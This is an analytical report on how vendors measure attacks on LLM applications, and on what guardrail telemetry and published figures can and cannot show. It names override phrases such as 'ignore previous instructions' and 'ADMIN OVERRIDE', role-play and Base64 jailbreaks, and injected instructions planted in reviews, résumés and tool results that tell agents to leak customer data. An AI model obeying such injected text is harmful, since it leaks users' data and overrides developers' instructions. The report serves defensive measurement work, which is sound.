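# Measuring real-world attacks on LLM applications: what production telemetry can and cannot show

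## What counts as an attack on an LLM application?

An LLM application is a product that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. Examples include support chatbots, document summarisers and coding agents. Because ordinary language can influence what the model does, anyone who can get text into its input can try to make it do something the developer did not want. Security companies, model providers and academic researchers count such attempts and publish the counts as evidence about threats to these products.

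The security company Lakera makes Lakera Guard, a product that inspects the traffic of LLM applications. Lakera's *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends* gives a typical count. It reports that nearly 60% of the attacks Lakera Guard observed over 30 days were attempts to extract system instructions, the hidden text a developer writes to tell the model how to behave. What this figure means depends on what Lakera counted as an attack, and on whether fifty attempts by one person count as one attack or fifty. The figure also does not show whether any of the attempts worked.

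### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant, "My kettle leaks. Can I still return it?" The application puts a system prompt before the question, containing the developer's hidden instructions, such as "You help customers of this shop. Be brief. Never promise a refund." It then searches the shop's own documents and adds whatever seems relevant, perhaps the returns policy and some product reviews. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation. The model processes all of this as one text and outputs a reply for the customer or a tool call, which is structured text that makes ordinary software do something, such as look up an order or print a return label. The application adds the result of the tool call to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. An application that works in this loop is an agent.

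The application is vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the product reviews all reach the model through one channel, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits this combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. Developers try to keep the two apart by wrapping user text in markers or training models to rank some sources above others, but according to the taxonomy, current defences do not stop every attack technique.

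*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) puts the same idea in symbols. An application uses an instruction prompt *X* and data *d* to perform an intended task *t*. The attacker changes *d* to *d′* so that the application performs a different task *t′*. In the paper's example, *X* is an instruction to summarise a document, and the attacker adds a line to the document asking for the plot of Harry Potter instead.

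The type of attack depends on who added the line. If the user of the summariser typed it to make the model disregard the developer's instructions, this is direct prompt injection. If the document's author put it there and an unsuspecting user uploaded the file, it is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in content that the model processes on someone else's behalf. A job applicant attempts indirect injection by writing "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page, hoping that the employer's résumé scanner will follow the instruction. The difference matters because a third party mounts the indirect attack and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the user is often the one who suffers. Attackers' aims also vary. In an October 2025 post reproduced in Simon Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that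 an attacker may want only to bias an agent's opinion while it shops, or may want it to fetch and leak private data.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model produce what its safety rules forbid. If a chatbot's rules forbid swearing, a user might ask it to write the part of a foul-mouthed sailor in a play. Role-play like this is a standard technique in the taxonomy, as are encoding the request in a cipher and translating it into a less common language.

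System-prompt extraction is an attempt to make the model reveal its system prompt, and it can be as simple as asking the model to repeat every sentence of the conversation so far. The attacker may gain little, but a good system prompt can embody a lot of specialist work, and companies sometimes treat theirs as a commercial secret. The prompt can also help an attacker plan further attacks by showing how the application works. Lakera notes that even in early agents it contains tool descriptions, policy limits and workflow logic.

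### Labels that overlap

Specialists do not agree on how these categories fit together. Willison, a software developer who named prompt injection by analogy with an older attack on databases, holds that prompt injection occurs only when trusted and untrusted text are joined. His definitions, as quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, make jailbreaking a separate class that targets the safety filters inside the model. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Conversely, *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models (2024)*, which sorted seventeen variants into six direct and four indirect classes, found that many sources called direct injections jailbreaks.

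Others reject this separation. *Raccoon* (2024), a benchmark for prompt extraction, treats both jailbreaking and extraction as types of direct prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It was published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks many developers use. Vassilev and colleagues take a middle position. Their broad category, direct prompting attacks, covers any attack the user makes through the prompt. Jailbreaks belong to this category, and direct prompt injection is the subset that works against higher-trust instructions such as a system prompt.

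A single request can fit two categories of attack. A customer who tells a shop's assistant to forget its instructions and recite an obscene limerick is trying to override the developer's prompt and also asking for forbidden output. If the counting system allows only one label per request, someone has to choose which category to record, and that choice changes the reported share of each category even though the customer did the same thing.

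### Attacks with a model, and attacks on the server

The term "AI attacks" also covers crimes that use a model as a tool. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and sends it to a thousand strangers has attacked the strangers. The chatbot worked as designed, and the exchange may look ordinary. If the fraudster had to jailbreak the model to get the letter, there were two attacks with different victims, and only the jailbreak counts as an attack on an LLM application.

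The other is an attack on the machine that hosts the model. A program that scans the internet for unprotected model servers, in order to use their computing power for free, may never send a manipulative prompt. It needs an unprotected server, whatever model that server runs. *Lakera Bulletin* (_Val_, 2026), a newsletter on the user forum of the security company Check Point, relayed a figure of more than 91,000 attack sessions against AI infrastructure between October 2025 and January 2026, including systematic probing of LLM endpoints (the network addresses at which models accept requests). This figure describes a different activity from Lakera's 60%, so the two can't meaningfully be added together.

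### The problem of intent

Someone asks the shop's assistant, "What instructions did your developer give you?" The log entry is the same whether that person is a thief who wants to copy the product, a customer who has just read an article about system prompts, a tester the shop is paying to look for weaknesses, or a student doing homework.

Lakera's own examples show that a prompt's wording is weak evidence of whether it is a real attack. One prompt in its 30-day sample is written as a course exercise, with a course number and a threat-modelling task, and asks the model to simulate extracting its instructions for educational purposes. Lakera treats the classroom framing as a disguise. It may well be one, but a student copying out a real assignment would produce much the same text. Lakera also counts exploratory probes, including requests "with no obvious harmful intent", and interprets them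 as reconnaissance. The sample also includes activity in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, part of an online game that Lakera built for learning about AI security, in which players are meant to try to trick a model.

Definitions differ on whether an attack requires intent. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by what the prompt's author intends. OWASP's 2025 entry does not require intent for direct injection, so input that triggers unexpected behaviour by accident also counts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's 2026 edition likewise covers input from both "a legitimate user" and a malicious one. OWASP's approach is sensible for developers, who have to fix a flaw regardless of who triggers it. It is a problem for anyone counting attackers, because the count would include users who triggered a flaw by accident.

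Most counts of attacks on LLM applications don't settle what an attack is. A guardrail is a filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. It works mainly from text, which does not show its author's purpose, though account history or a tester's registration might help. So in practice, a guardrail's total counts text that looks like an attack, whether or not the author intended one.

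Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless request that the detector marks as an attack. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous message, I've found the order number" could cause one, since the phrase resembles a classic injection. A miss is a real attack that the detector lets through. Lakera gives the example of a request for system details written as a computer command and placed inside what looks like a block of settings, which simple pattern filters often overlook. Whether the curious customer counts as a false alarm depends on how we define an attack, so two people can examine the same flagged requests and reach different error rates without either making a mistake.

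### Attempt, flagged event, success, incident

This report uses separate terms for the stages of an attack. An attempt is an attack that somebody tried. A flagged event is a request that a detector marked as an attack, rightly or wrongly. A success is an attack that achieved its aim, and an incident is an event in which someone was harmed or an attacker compromised a system.

These categories overlap rather than forming a funnel in which each is a subset of the one before. A false alarm is a flagged event with no attempt behind it, and the most worrying successes are those that no detector flagged. A successful attack also doesn't always cause an incident. If an attacker gets the kettle shop's assistant to recite its system prompt, and the prompt contains only advice about being brief, the attack has succeeded but done the shop almost no harm.

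Two similar figures show the problem with conflating the stages. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Lakera reports that about 60% of the activity it labelled as attacks targeted system prompts. The first figure is a success rate from a test, whereas Lakera's counts attempts whether or not they succeeded.

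Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, which OWASP (2026) describes as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP explains this by saying that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if most attempts were made without serious intent, or if most successful attacks did little damage, and the count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

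### What one "attack" stands for

Every total also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose someone writes a script that tries 25 wordings of a request for the shop's system prompt in a single session, then runs it 40 times from six rented servers. The log would contain 1,000 requests (40 × 25) in 40 sessions from six source addresses. An analyst who noticed the identical wordings and regular timing would call it one campaign, meaning a set of actions by the same person or group towards the same end.

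If 250 unrelated customers each try a jailbreak in the same week, from a home connection and in one session of two requests, they add 500 requests to the log.

| Unit of counting | Extraction script | Jailbreaking customers | Extraction as a share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| Sessions | 40 | 250 | 14% |
| Source addresses | 6 | 250 | 2% |
| Campaigns or separate individuals | 1 | 250 | 0.4% |

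System-prompt extraction is the largest threat to this shop when counted by requests, but it is negligible when counted by people. Both figures are correct, but a headline based on the first row would mislead a reader who was thinking of the last row. The units are also imperfect. A whole office can share one address, a single attacker can rent hundreds, and grouping requests into campaigns takes judgement. Studies of web content count pages or hosts (the servers that pages come from), and a site template can copy one hidden sentence onto thousands of pages.

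Publishers do not always distinguish attacks from attack sessions, though a session can hold one request or several hundred. The *Lakera Bulletin* item on AI infrastructure has "91,000+ Attacks Observed" in its heading and "91,000+ attack sessions" in the sentence below.

### Where the counts come from

Published figures rest on four kinds of evidence. Telemetry, the records a running system sends out about its own use, comes from applications behind a guardrail and captures what their actual users typed. Honeypots are decoy servers with no legitimate users, which researchers run to record whoever contacts them. In a web scan, researchers search large numbers of pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, whether or not any model processes those pages. Incident records collect cases where somebody noticed harm or a compromised system and reported it.

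## How do companies record attacks on deployed applications?

To count attacks, a company needs a sensor, which is software that inspects or copies the text passing through an application. The sensor could be a firewall in front of the application, a guardrail service that the application calls, tracing code inside the application, the model provider's own monitoring, or the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Each type of sensor receives different text, so two companies could monitor the same application in the same week and report different attacks, even if both reports are accurate.

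### Where the sensor sits

A web application firewall inspects requests on their way from the internet to an application. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes one with detectors for prompt injection, personal data and unsafe topics. The firewall receives the customer's question and network address, but not the system prompt, the returns policy or the product reviews, which the shop's software adds afterwards. Akamai, which like Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies, sells a similar product that evaluates the model's replies as well as the user's prompts, according to Meiri (2026) in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. A company can also put a gateway between the application and the model, where it receives the whole text the application has assembled. Zuplo's *Akamai Firewall for AI* describes a gateway that calls Akamai's detector on the outgoing prompt and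 again on the response.

An application that uses a guardrail service sends it a copy of the conversation and waits for a verdict. One such service is Check Point AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard. According to Check Point's *Screening Agent Conversations*, each message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool. The service screens the user's text, the model's output, tool calls and tool results, but not system prompts, which it treats as trusted.

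Developers decide what to send to the service. In *Guard API Endpoint*, Check Point advises them to add the text of retrieved documents as extra messages with the user role. The service cannot detect an instruction hidden in a review if the shop's developers leave the reviews out. If they include the reviews as advised, a poisoned review has the same role as the customer's question, so direct and indirect injection look the same in a log that records only the role.

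Tracing, which is code that developers add to an application to record each step it takes, can give the fullest record. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* lists system prompts, input and output messages, tool definitions, tool calls and tool results among the data its tracing product stores. Sobolik (2024), in *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data*, recommends tracing the retrieval step in particular, because an innocent question can pull in a malicious document. Investigators can then check the database's log to find out how the document got there. But developers often record much less. Grafana's plugins for coding agents send only metadata by default, such as the model's name, tool names and timing, and the prompts stay on the user's machine.

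The model provider receives everything an application sends to the model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which businesses use to send text to its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. The provider knows which business account sent a request, but it can usually tell which user was behind it only if the business passes on an identifier.

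Companies can also put a sensor in the runtime, the software that executes an agent's tool calls. In one of Check Point's examples, a customer asks about the status of an order, and the agent prepares to export a customer's bank details to an outside email address. The detector compares the proposed call with the trusted messages, finds no reason for it and flags it, even though no message contains an attack. A sensor here therefore records dangerous actions whether they result from a hidden instruction or a model error. It also misses manipulation that doesn't lead to a dangerous action, since Check Point does not flag calls that are merely off-topic. OpenAI publishes a similar check, which records the tool call or tool output, a confidence score, the threshold and the recent messages. Not every developer can add such a check. Matsuzaki explains in *Securing AI agents* that teams using a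 managed agent system have less control over where a guardrail goes than teams that build their own.

The table gives the usual case for each position, though developers can often configure a product to receive more or less.

| Sensor | User text | System prompt | Retrieved documents | Tool results | Output | User identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall in front of the application | Yes | No | No | No | Some products | Network address |
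| Gateway between application and model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the developer attaches it |
| Guardrail service | If sent | If sent, but not screened | If sent | If sent | If sent | If the developer attaches it |
| Tracing inside the application | If switched on | If switched on | If switched on | If switched on | If switched on | If the developer records it |
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Business account |
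| Tool runtime | Recent messages | Sometimes | If a tool fetched them | Yes | Tool calls | Account the agent acts for |

### Which attacks each position misses

A firewall that sits between users and an application doesn't receive the content the application retrieves, so it can miss indirect injections. Suppose someone posts a kettle review that instructs the assistant to tell anyone who asks about returns to send their card number to a certain address. When a customer asks whether a leaking kettle can go back, the firewall receives only that question. If it also inspects replies, it might catch the request for a card number, but it has no record of where the request came from. Its count of indirect injections would stay close to zero even if every review on the site contained such an instruction. When a firewall's operator reports that nearly all attacks are direct, the firewall's position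 is enough to explain the result.

Direct injection is the easiest type of attack to record, because the attack is in the user's text. Most jailbreaks are easy to record for the same reason, unless the attacker spreads the attempt over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A detector that checks each request separately may flag neither request.

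When a user tries to extract the system prompt, the user's text shows the attempt. To find out whether it worked, an analyst needs to compare the reply with the system prompt. Tracing code and the model provider have access to both. A firewall in front of the application has access to at most the reply, which isn't enough to confirm the extraction because the model may have made up a convincing prompt.

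### From request to flagged event

There are about nine steps between a customer's message and a published percentage, though their order varies between products. The first is capture, which determines what text reaches the detector. Cloudflare scans only JSON requests to endpoints labelled as LLM endpoints. Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy* lets a recognised request through unscanned if its JSON is too malformed to read. The total therefore excludes any attacks in these unscanned requests.

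How often an application calls the screening service also affects the reported attack rate. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Dashboard* defines the detection rate as the percentage of calls to the service in which it detected at least one threat. Check Point recommends a call at every step of an agent's work. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 questions, and the service detects injections in 10 of them. With one call per question, the detection rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the assistant makes four calls per question (for the question, a tool call, the tool's result and the reply), the same 10 detections give a rate of 10/4,000, or 0.25%. Calling too rarely can leave content unscreened, because the service screens only the latest exchange, on the assumption that it has already screened everything earlier. If the shop calls it once, at the end of a turn that involved a tool, the service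 screens the tool's result and the final reply but not the customer's question.

Operators with a lot of traffic may then estimate totals from a sample. Cloudflare's *Sampling* gives an example in which a system samples 10% of events, finds 5,000, and reports 50,000. If each event has an independent one-in-ten chance of selection, the standard error for a total this large is only about 670 events, or 1.3%. Estimates for rare attacks are much less accurate. If only 20 of the 50,000 events were attempts of some unusual kind, the sample would have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of containing none of them, and if it contained exactly one, the estimate would be ten. Cloudflare samples only when volumes are high, and its Enterprise customers can get the raw logs.

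Redaction removes personal data from the stored text. Check Point replaces names, email addresses and card numbers with placeholders before it saves a prompt. Grafana offers a similar filter for passwords and other secrets, but developers have to switch it on. Redaction protects users, but it also destroys evidence. In another of Check Point's examples, a tool result contains an order to email all customer data to the attacker's address. Masking would replace that address with a placeholder, removing what was probably the best clue that many similar messages came from one person. Some other clues would remain, since Check Point (2026) lists network addresses, session IDs and prompt embeddings among the data it processes. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and analysts can use them to find similar prompts.

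The detector gives each text a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. According to Cloudflare's *Firewall for AI (beta)*, its injection score runs from 1 to 99. Lower scores are more suspicious. The example rule in Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* applies when the injection score is below 30 and a separate score for automated traffic is below 20. A person typing an injection by hand could therefore get an injection score of 1 and still not trigger the rule. A customer who dropped the second condition might record far more attacks from identical traffic.

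Check Point lets its customers choose among sensitivity levels and warns that its default policy is "intentionally strict" and will probably flag too much for production use. A higher sensitivity catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. A total of flagged attacks across customers therefore combines results from different thresholds, unless the vendor rescores everything at a single setting.

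The number of attacks an analyst counts can depend on which log field they use. Check Point's customers can run the service in Detect mode, which logs threats without blocking anyone. In this mode, the service prevents blocking by setting the "flagged" field to false in every response. An analyst who counts attacks by that field will find none, even if the detectors found many.

### From flagged event to published figure

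Companies then assign each flagged event a category. Cloudflare's prompt-injection category includes both attempts to make a model ignore its instructions and attempts to make it reveal its system prompt. Check Point's examples give the type "prompt_attack" to both a user's demand for the system prompt and a tool result with a hidden instruction to email customer data. These labels are too broad to produce a figure like Lakera's 60% for system-prompt extraction. Analysts or another program must sort the events further, and the result depends on the rules they use.

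Adding a detection category can raise the total number of recorded attacks even if users' behavior doesn't change. Meiri writes that Akamai's customers will soon have a detector for reconnaissance, which includes questions about what an assistant can do, which tools it has and which requests it refuses. Meiri acknowledges that each question may look harmless on its own. After customers turn the detector on, a graph of suspicious activity could jump solely because of the new detector.

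Analysts deduplicate records by deciding which ones describe the same attack. Without this step, totals can grow even if the number of attacks doesn't. The dashboard in Cloudflare's *Security Events* counts events rather than requests, so one request that triggers three security features appears as three events. If a customer's policy covers tool definitions (the descriptions of each tool that the model receives), Check Point screens them every time the application sends them. One poisoned definition in a busy application could therefore produce thousands of detections.

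Some applications also submit a reply for screening in pieces while the model is still writing it. In Check Point's example, the detector flags the partial reply "when I have spare time I like to kill", then passes it when the sentence continues with "time by playing video games". Unless someone removes the first result, the log still records the harmless reply as a threat. Connection tests can also end up in the log. For example, Bifrost, a gateway that works with Lakera Guard, checks its connection by sending an ordinary screening request.

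Google's published account of attacks on Workspace, its suite of email and office software, describes a catalogue of attack techniques rather than a log of traffic. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers whom it pays for discoveries, and public reports. Staff reproduce each vulnerability, check for duplicates and assign a category. The catalogue helps engineers who need to fix every flaw, but its category totals would not show how often anyone attacks Workspace users, because a technique demonstrated once and a technique criminals use daily would each take up one entry. Google also trains and tests its defences on artificial variants of the attacks, which it generates itself.

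Human reviewers can often correct only a detector's false alarms, because they never see the attacks it missed. Under the rules in a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, reviewers could read prompts only after the monitoring system had flagged them. Microsoft may capture only a sample of those flagged prompts.

Finally, the publisher aggregates the data, choosing a period, a unit and a way of combining customers. Suppose one shop makes 90,000 requests, of which the detector flags 900 (1%), and another makes 10,000, of which it flags 1,000 (10%). Pooling the requests gives a rate of 1.9%. Averaging the two shops' rates gives 5.5%. The publisher could report either figure as its customers' attack rate. It also has to decide whether to include test traffic. Check Point suggests that customers keep separate projects for testing and production, and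 a publisher that combined the two would count customers' own security exercises as attacks.

### Who keeps the prompts, and for how long

Anyone who wanted to check these choices would need the original prompts, and operators differ in how many they keep.

| Service | Stored by default | How long | What customers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point AI Guardrails, cloud version | Prompts and outputs, with personal data masked | The subscription plus three months | Switch off prompt storage, delete prompts, or host the software themselves |
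| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Request metadata, without prompts or responses | 30 days for security events on the Enterprise plan | Log full requests, encrypted with the customer's key |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons | Apply for exclusion of their content |

Akamai's retention terms depend partly on the contract. Its *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions* refers to automated retention policies and, where applicable, data processing agreements. Short retention periods prevent anyone from checking the records later. Cloudflare's dashboard exports at most 500 events at a time, so a customer who wants a year's record has to collect it continuously by other means.

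Many customers want providers to keep even less. The prompts that a bank or hospital sends may contain account details or diagnoses, and the institution has legal duties to the people concerned. This led to a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the rule would be unpopular but was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult. By September, the company had changed its policy, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. It now offers eligible customers a temporary option without retention for their internal applications,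 and from autumn 2026 it is introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

These arrangements affect the counts of attacks as well as the archives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explained that its safety systems for customers without data retention evaluated each interaction separately at the time. An attack spread over ten conversations might therefore be recorded for a customer with retention but missed for one without it. OpenAI's API documentation now lists an extension of those systems, Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across related conversations while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but not the text, so they could count the alerts but could not check how many were false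 unless customers chose to share the prompts.

Outside researchers have even less access. A guardrail vendor usually handles prompts on its customers' behalf, under contracts that limit what it may do with them, and a shopper who asks a chatbot about a kettle has not agreed to appear in a research dataset. Masking names does not fully protect users, because the details of a complaint or a business plan can identify its author. Some vendors are also technically unable to share the text. In 2020, Cloudflare's *Encrypting your WAF Payloads with Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE)* described a design in which the customer's key encrypts the suspicious part of a request so that no Cloudflare employee can examine it.

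For these reasons, nobody outside the company that issued them can recompute most published attack figures. A Check Point customer can more easily check figures for its own traffic, because Check Point can export the customer's logs line by line, with the screened text and the detectors' results. If the customer has switched off prompt logging, however, the exported records include the results but leave the message fields empty. An auditor could then recount the detections but could not check whether any of them were correct.

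## Which attacks dominate vendor reports, and why?

Attempts to extract the system prompt came first in Lakera's ranking for late 2025, ahead of attempts to obtain forbidden content. A 2024 report from Pillar Security ranks techniques rather than goals, with "ignore previous instructions" first. In its 2026 report, Check Point tracked the length of malicious prompts and found that detections of long ones rose sharply while those of short ones barely changed. All three results depend on choices that the companies only partly describe.

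### Techniques and targets in 2024

In October 2024 Pillar Security, which sells guardrails and security testing for AI applications, published an analysis of telemetry from more than 2,000 LLM applications. The telemetry covered three months, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024). In *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, Pillar's chief executive, Sarig (2024), reported that jailbreak attempts got past an application's guardrails 20% of the time. Attackers needed 42 seconds and five interactions on average, and 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

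The security news site SC Media reported that the attacks fell into two groups, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The most common jailbreak technique was telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The "strong arm" attack, a forceful command such as "ADMIN OVERRIDE", was second. Base64 encoding, which rewrites a request as characters that a model can decode but a simple filter may not recognise, was third. Someone who types "ignore previous instructions" may want the system prompt, an obscene poem or a free essay, so Pillar's ranking of techniques and Lakera's ranking of goals could both be correct for the same traffic.

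Sarig gives no count of attacks, no percentage for any technique and no rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Without the count, the 20% figure is hard to judge. If it came from 50 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. With 5,000 attempts, it would be about 1 point. Sarig also writes that attackers often try dozens of times and sometimes use tools that generate variations in bulk, so the attempts were probably not independent, and one persistent person could have changed the rate considerably.

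The 20% success rate and the five interactions may also be the same finding. If each interaction had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker would need five on average (1/0.2). Pillar may have measured the two separately, but it doesn't define an attempt, so readers can't tell whether it did.

It is also unclear which attacks the 42-second average covers. SC Media applies it to attacks in general, while Sarig's question-and-answer section applies it to successful ones. SC Media gives a range from 4 seconds to 14 minutes. With an average of 42 seconds, fewer than one attack in 20 can have lasted the full 14 minutes. Five interactions in 42 seconds is about eight seconds each, a pace that a person pasting in ready-made prompts could match, so the average does not establish Sarig's conclusion that attacks happen "at machine speed".

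Pillar's 90% is the share of successful attacks that leaked sensitive data. Williams (2024), in *Pillar Security reveals critical GenAI vulnerability risks*, called it a success rate, which would mean that nearly every attack worked. If Pillar's 20% success rate and the 90% describe the same set of attacks, 1,000 attempts would produce 200 successes and 180 leaks, so 18% of attempts would leak something. According to the Cyentia research library's summary of Pillar's *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, successful attacks exposed sensitive information mainly through prompt leaking. If Pillar treated every system prompt as sensitive, the 90% would include leaks of harmless prompts.

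SC Media also reported that customer-support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications, and that customer service and support applications were the most targeted, with 25% of all attacks. If both figures describe the same group, "most targeted" is misleading. Support chatbots would have received the most attacks only because there were so many of them. Suppose there were 2,000 applications and 1,000 attacks. The 1,152 support chatbots would have received 250 attacks, or 0.22 each, and the other 848 applications would have received 750, or 0.88 each. Attackers would have hit the average support chatbot about a quarter as often as the average application of another type.

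However, the two figures may describe different groups. SC Media puts education at more than 30% of the applications, and chatbots for personalised customer interactions at a further 17.3%. With the 57.6%, these add up to more than 104%, so Pillar must have sorted the applications in at least two overlapping ways, probably by use and by industry. The other frequent targets SC Media lists (energy, consultancy and engineering software) are industries, so the 25% may belong to a customer-service industry whose share of the applications SC Media does not give. If that industry ran only 10% of the applications, they would have received, on average, three times as many attacks as applications elsewhere.

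The claim about models has a similar problem. Security Boulevard reports that attackers targeted GPT-4 more than any other commercial model, partly because it was widely used. A model that runs half of all applications would receive about half of all attacks even if attackers chose their targets without regard to the model. Dividing attacks by traffic would allow a useful comparison of both models and industries.

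### Game players in Lakera's sample

Lakera's figure of nearly 60% for system-prompt extraction comes from a 30-day window in the last quarter of 2025. Lakera names two main techniques behind these attempts, hypothetical scenarios and obfuscation. An attacker using a hypothetical scenario might ask the model to imagine that it is a developer reviewing the system's configuration. Obfuscation hides the request inside text that looks like code or settings. Some attackers also switched languages, as in one prompt that begins in English as a step in an internal security checklist, then asks in Arabic for the configuration.

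The second-largest category was content-safety bypass, in which people requested restricted material in the form of an analysis, a summary or fiction. Lakera next describes exploratory probing, which made up "a meaningful share". It quantifies attacks specific to agents, such as attempts to reach connected document stores, only as "some" or "several". Lakera gives a percentage only for extraction, so content-safety bypass could be anywhere from a small share to nearly 40% of the total.

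Lakera's download page calls the sample production attack traffic that Lakera Guard observed, but Lakera's article says the sample includes interactions in the game Gandalf: Agent Breaker. *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* (Underhill, 2025) described the data as attack activity across customer environments and did not mention the game. In a narrow sense, Lakera Guard observed the players too, because the game's final level runs every prompt through it, but few readers would take "production" to include a game.

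*Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf* (Kaser, 2025) reported the game's launch on 3 September 2025, four weeks before the quarter began. The game has ten mock applications, each with five difficulty levels. Lakera sets a goal for each application and scores every attempt from 0 to 100, and players need at least 75 to unlock the next level. The goals include making an application disclose its system prompt, obtaining a list of its tools, making a mental-health chatbot answer only in foul language, and leaking a victim's email address through a poisoned weather tool. Others are to make a legal assistant name a protected witness, get a travel planner to recommend a phishing link, and get a code reviewer to approve a hidden backdoor.

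System-prompt extraction was therefore one of several goals. If it was the goal in only one of the ten applications and players spread their attempts evenly, about 10% of the game's attempts would be aimed at it. The true share could be much higher, because players make more attempts on levels where they get stuck, and someone trying to fool the travel planner might first extract its system prompt to learn how it works. Lakera may also have counted requests for a tool list as system-prompt extraction.

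Games can also produce a very large number of attacks. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports on a closed trial of Agent Breaker in which 947 users produced 194,331 unique attacks, about 205 each. Of these, 10,935 (5.6%) reached the winning score. A guardrail that flagged 0.5% of customers' prompts would have to screen about 39 million prompts to flag 194,331. The trial was not the sample behind the 60%, but it shows how easily players' prompts could outnumber attackers' in a pooled total.

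Lakera's article doesn't give the number of attacks or the split between customers and players. The invented numbers below describe two samples of 10,000 attacks, and extraction makes up 60% of each.

| Invented sample | Attacks | Extraction attempts | Extraction share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A:** game | 8,000 | 5,600 | 70% |
| **A:** production | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| **A:** pooled | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
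| **B:** game | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| **B:** production | 8,000 | 5,800 | 72.5% |
| **B:** pooled | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

The pooled figure for extraction is three times its share of attacks on customers' applications in sample A, but lower than that share in sample B. Given the game's list of goals, sample B is at least as plausible as sample A, so including the players did not necessarily inflate the figure.

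In general, 0.60 = *gq* + (1 − *g*)*p*, where *g* is the game's share of all attacks, *q* is the extraction share in the game, and *p* is the extraction share in production. If *g* is 80%, *p* could be anything from 0% to 100%, but if *g* is 10%, *p* must lie between 56% and 67%. Lakera could make its headline figure much more informative by publishing the game's share of attacks, which would reveal nothing about individual customers.

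Other companies also use games as evidence about real attacks. The security company Pangea ran a challenge in which participants tried to manipulate LLMs. Its chief executive, Oliver Friedrichs, says in BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* that the challenge showed the company "real-world tactics" that attackers use today. A contest can show which techniques work, and criminals may well use the same ones. But it is poor evidence of how often attackers pursue each goal, because the organiser chooses the goals.

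### What the 2026 figures measure

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) also names system-prompt extraction as attackers' most common goal. That finding concerns attacks from late 2025, and the report links to Lakera's own article, so it does not independently confirm Lakera's result. The report's chapter on attacks against AI lists recurring techniques, including role play, obfuscation and manipulation over several messages, but does not rank them by frequency.

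The chapter's new telemetry covers January to May 2026 and compares short malicious prompts with long ones. Detection rates for short prompts stayed roughly stable, but detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of everything Check Point observed in May. Check Point Research reasons that long prompts are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents, web pages and tool results, so the rise is consistent with growth in indirect prompt injection. A web page promoting the report, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The telemetry supports the cautious wording but not the headline, because length is only a proxy for indirect injection. A user can paste in a long jailbreak, and a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation can be short.

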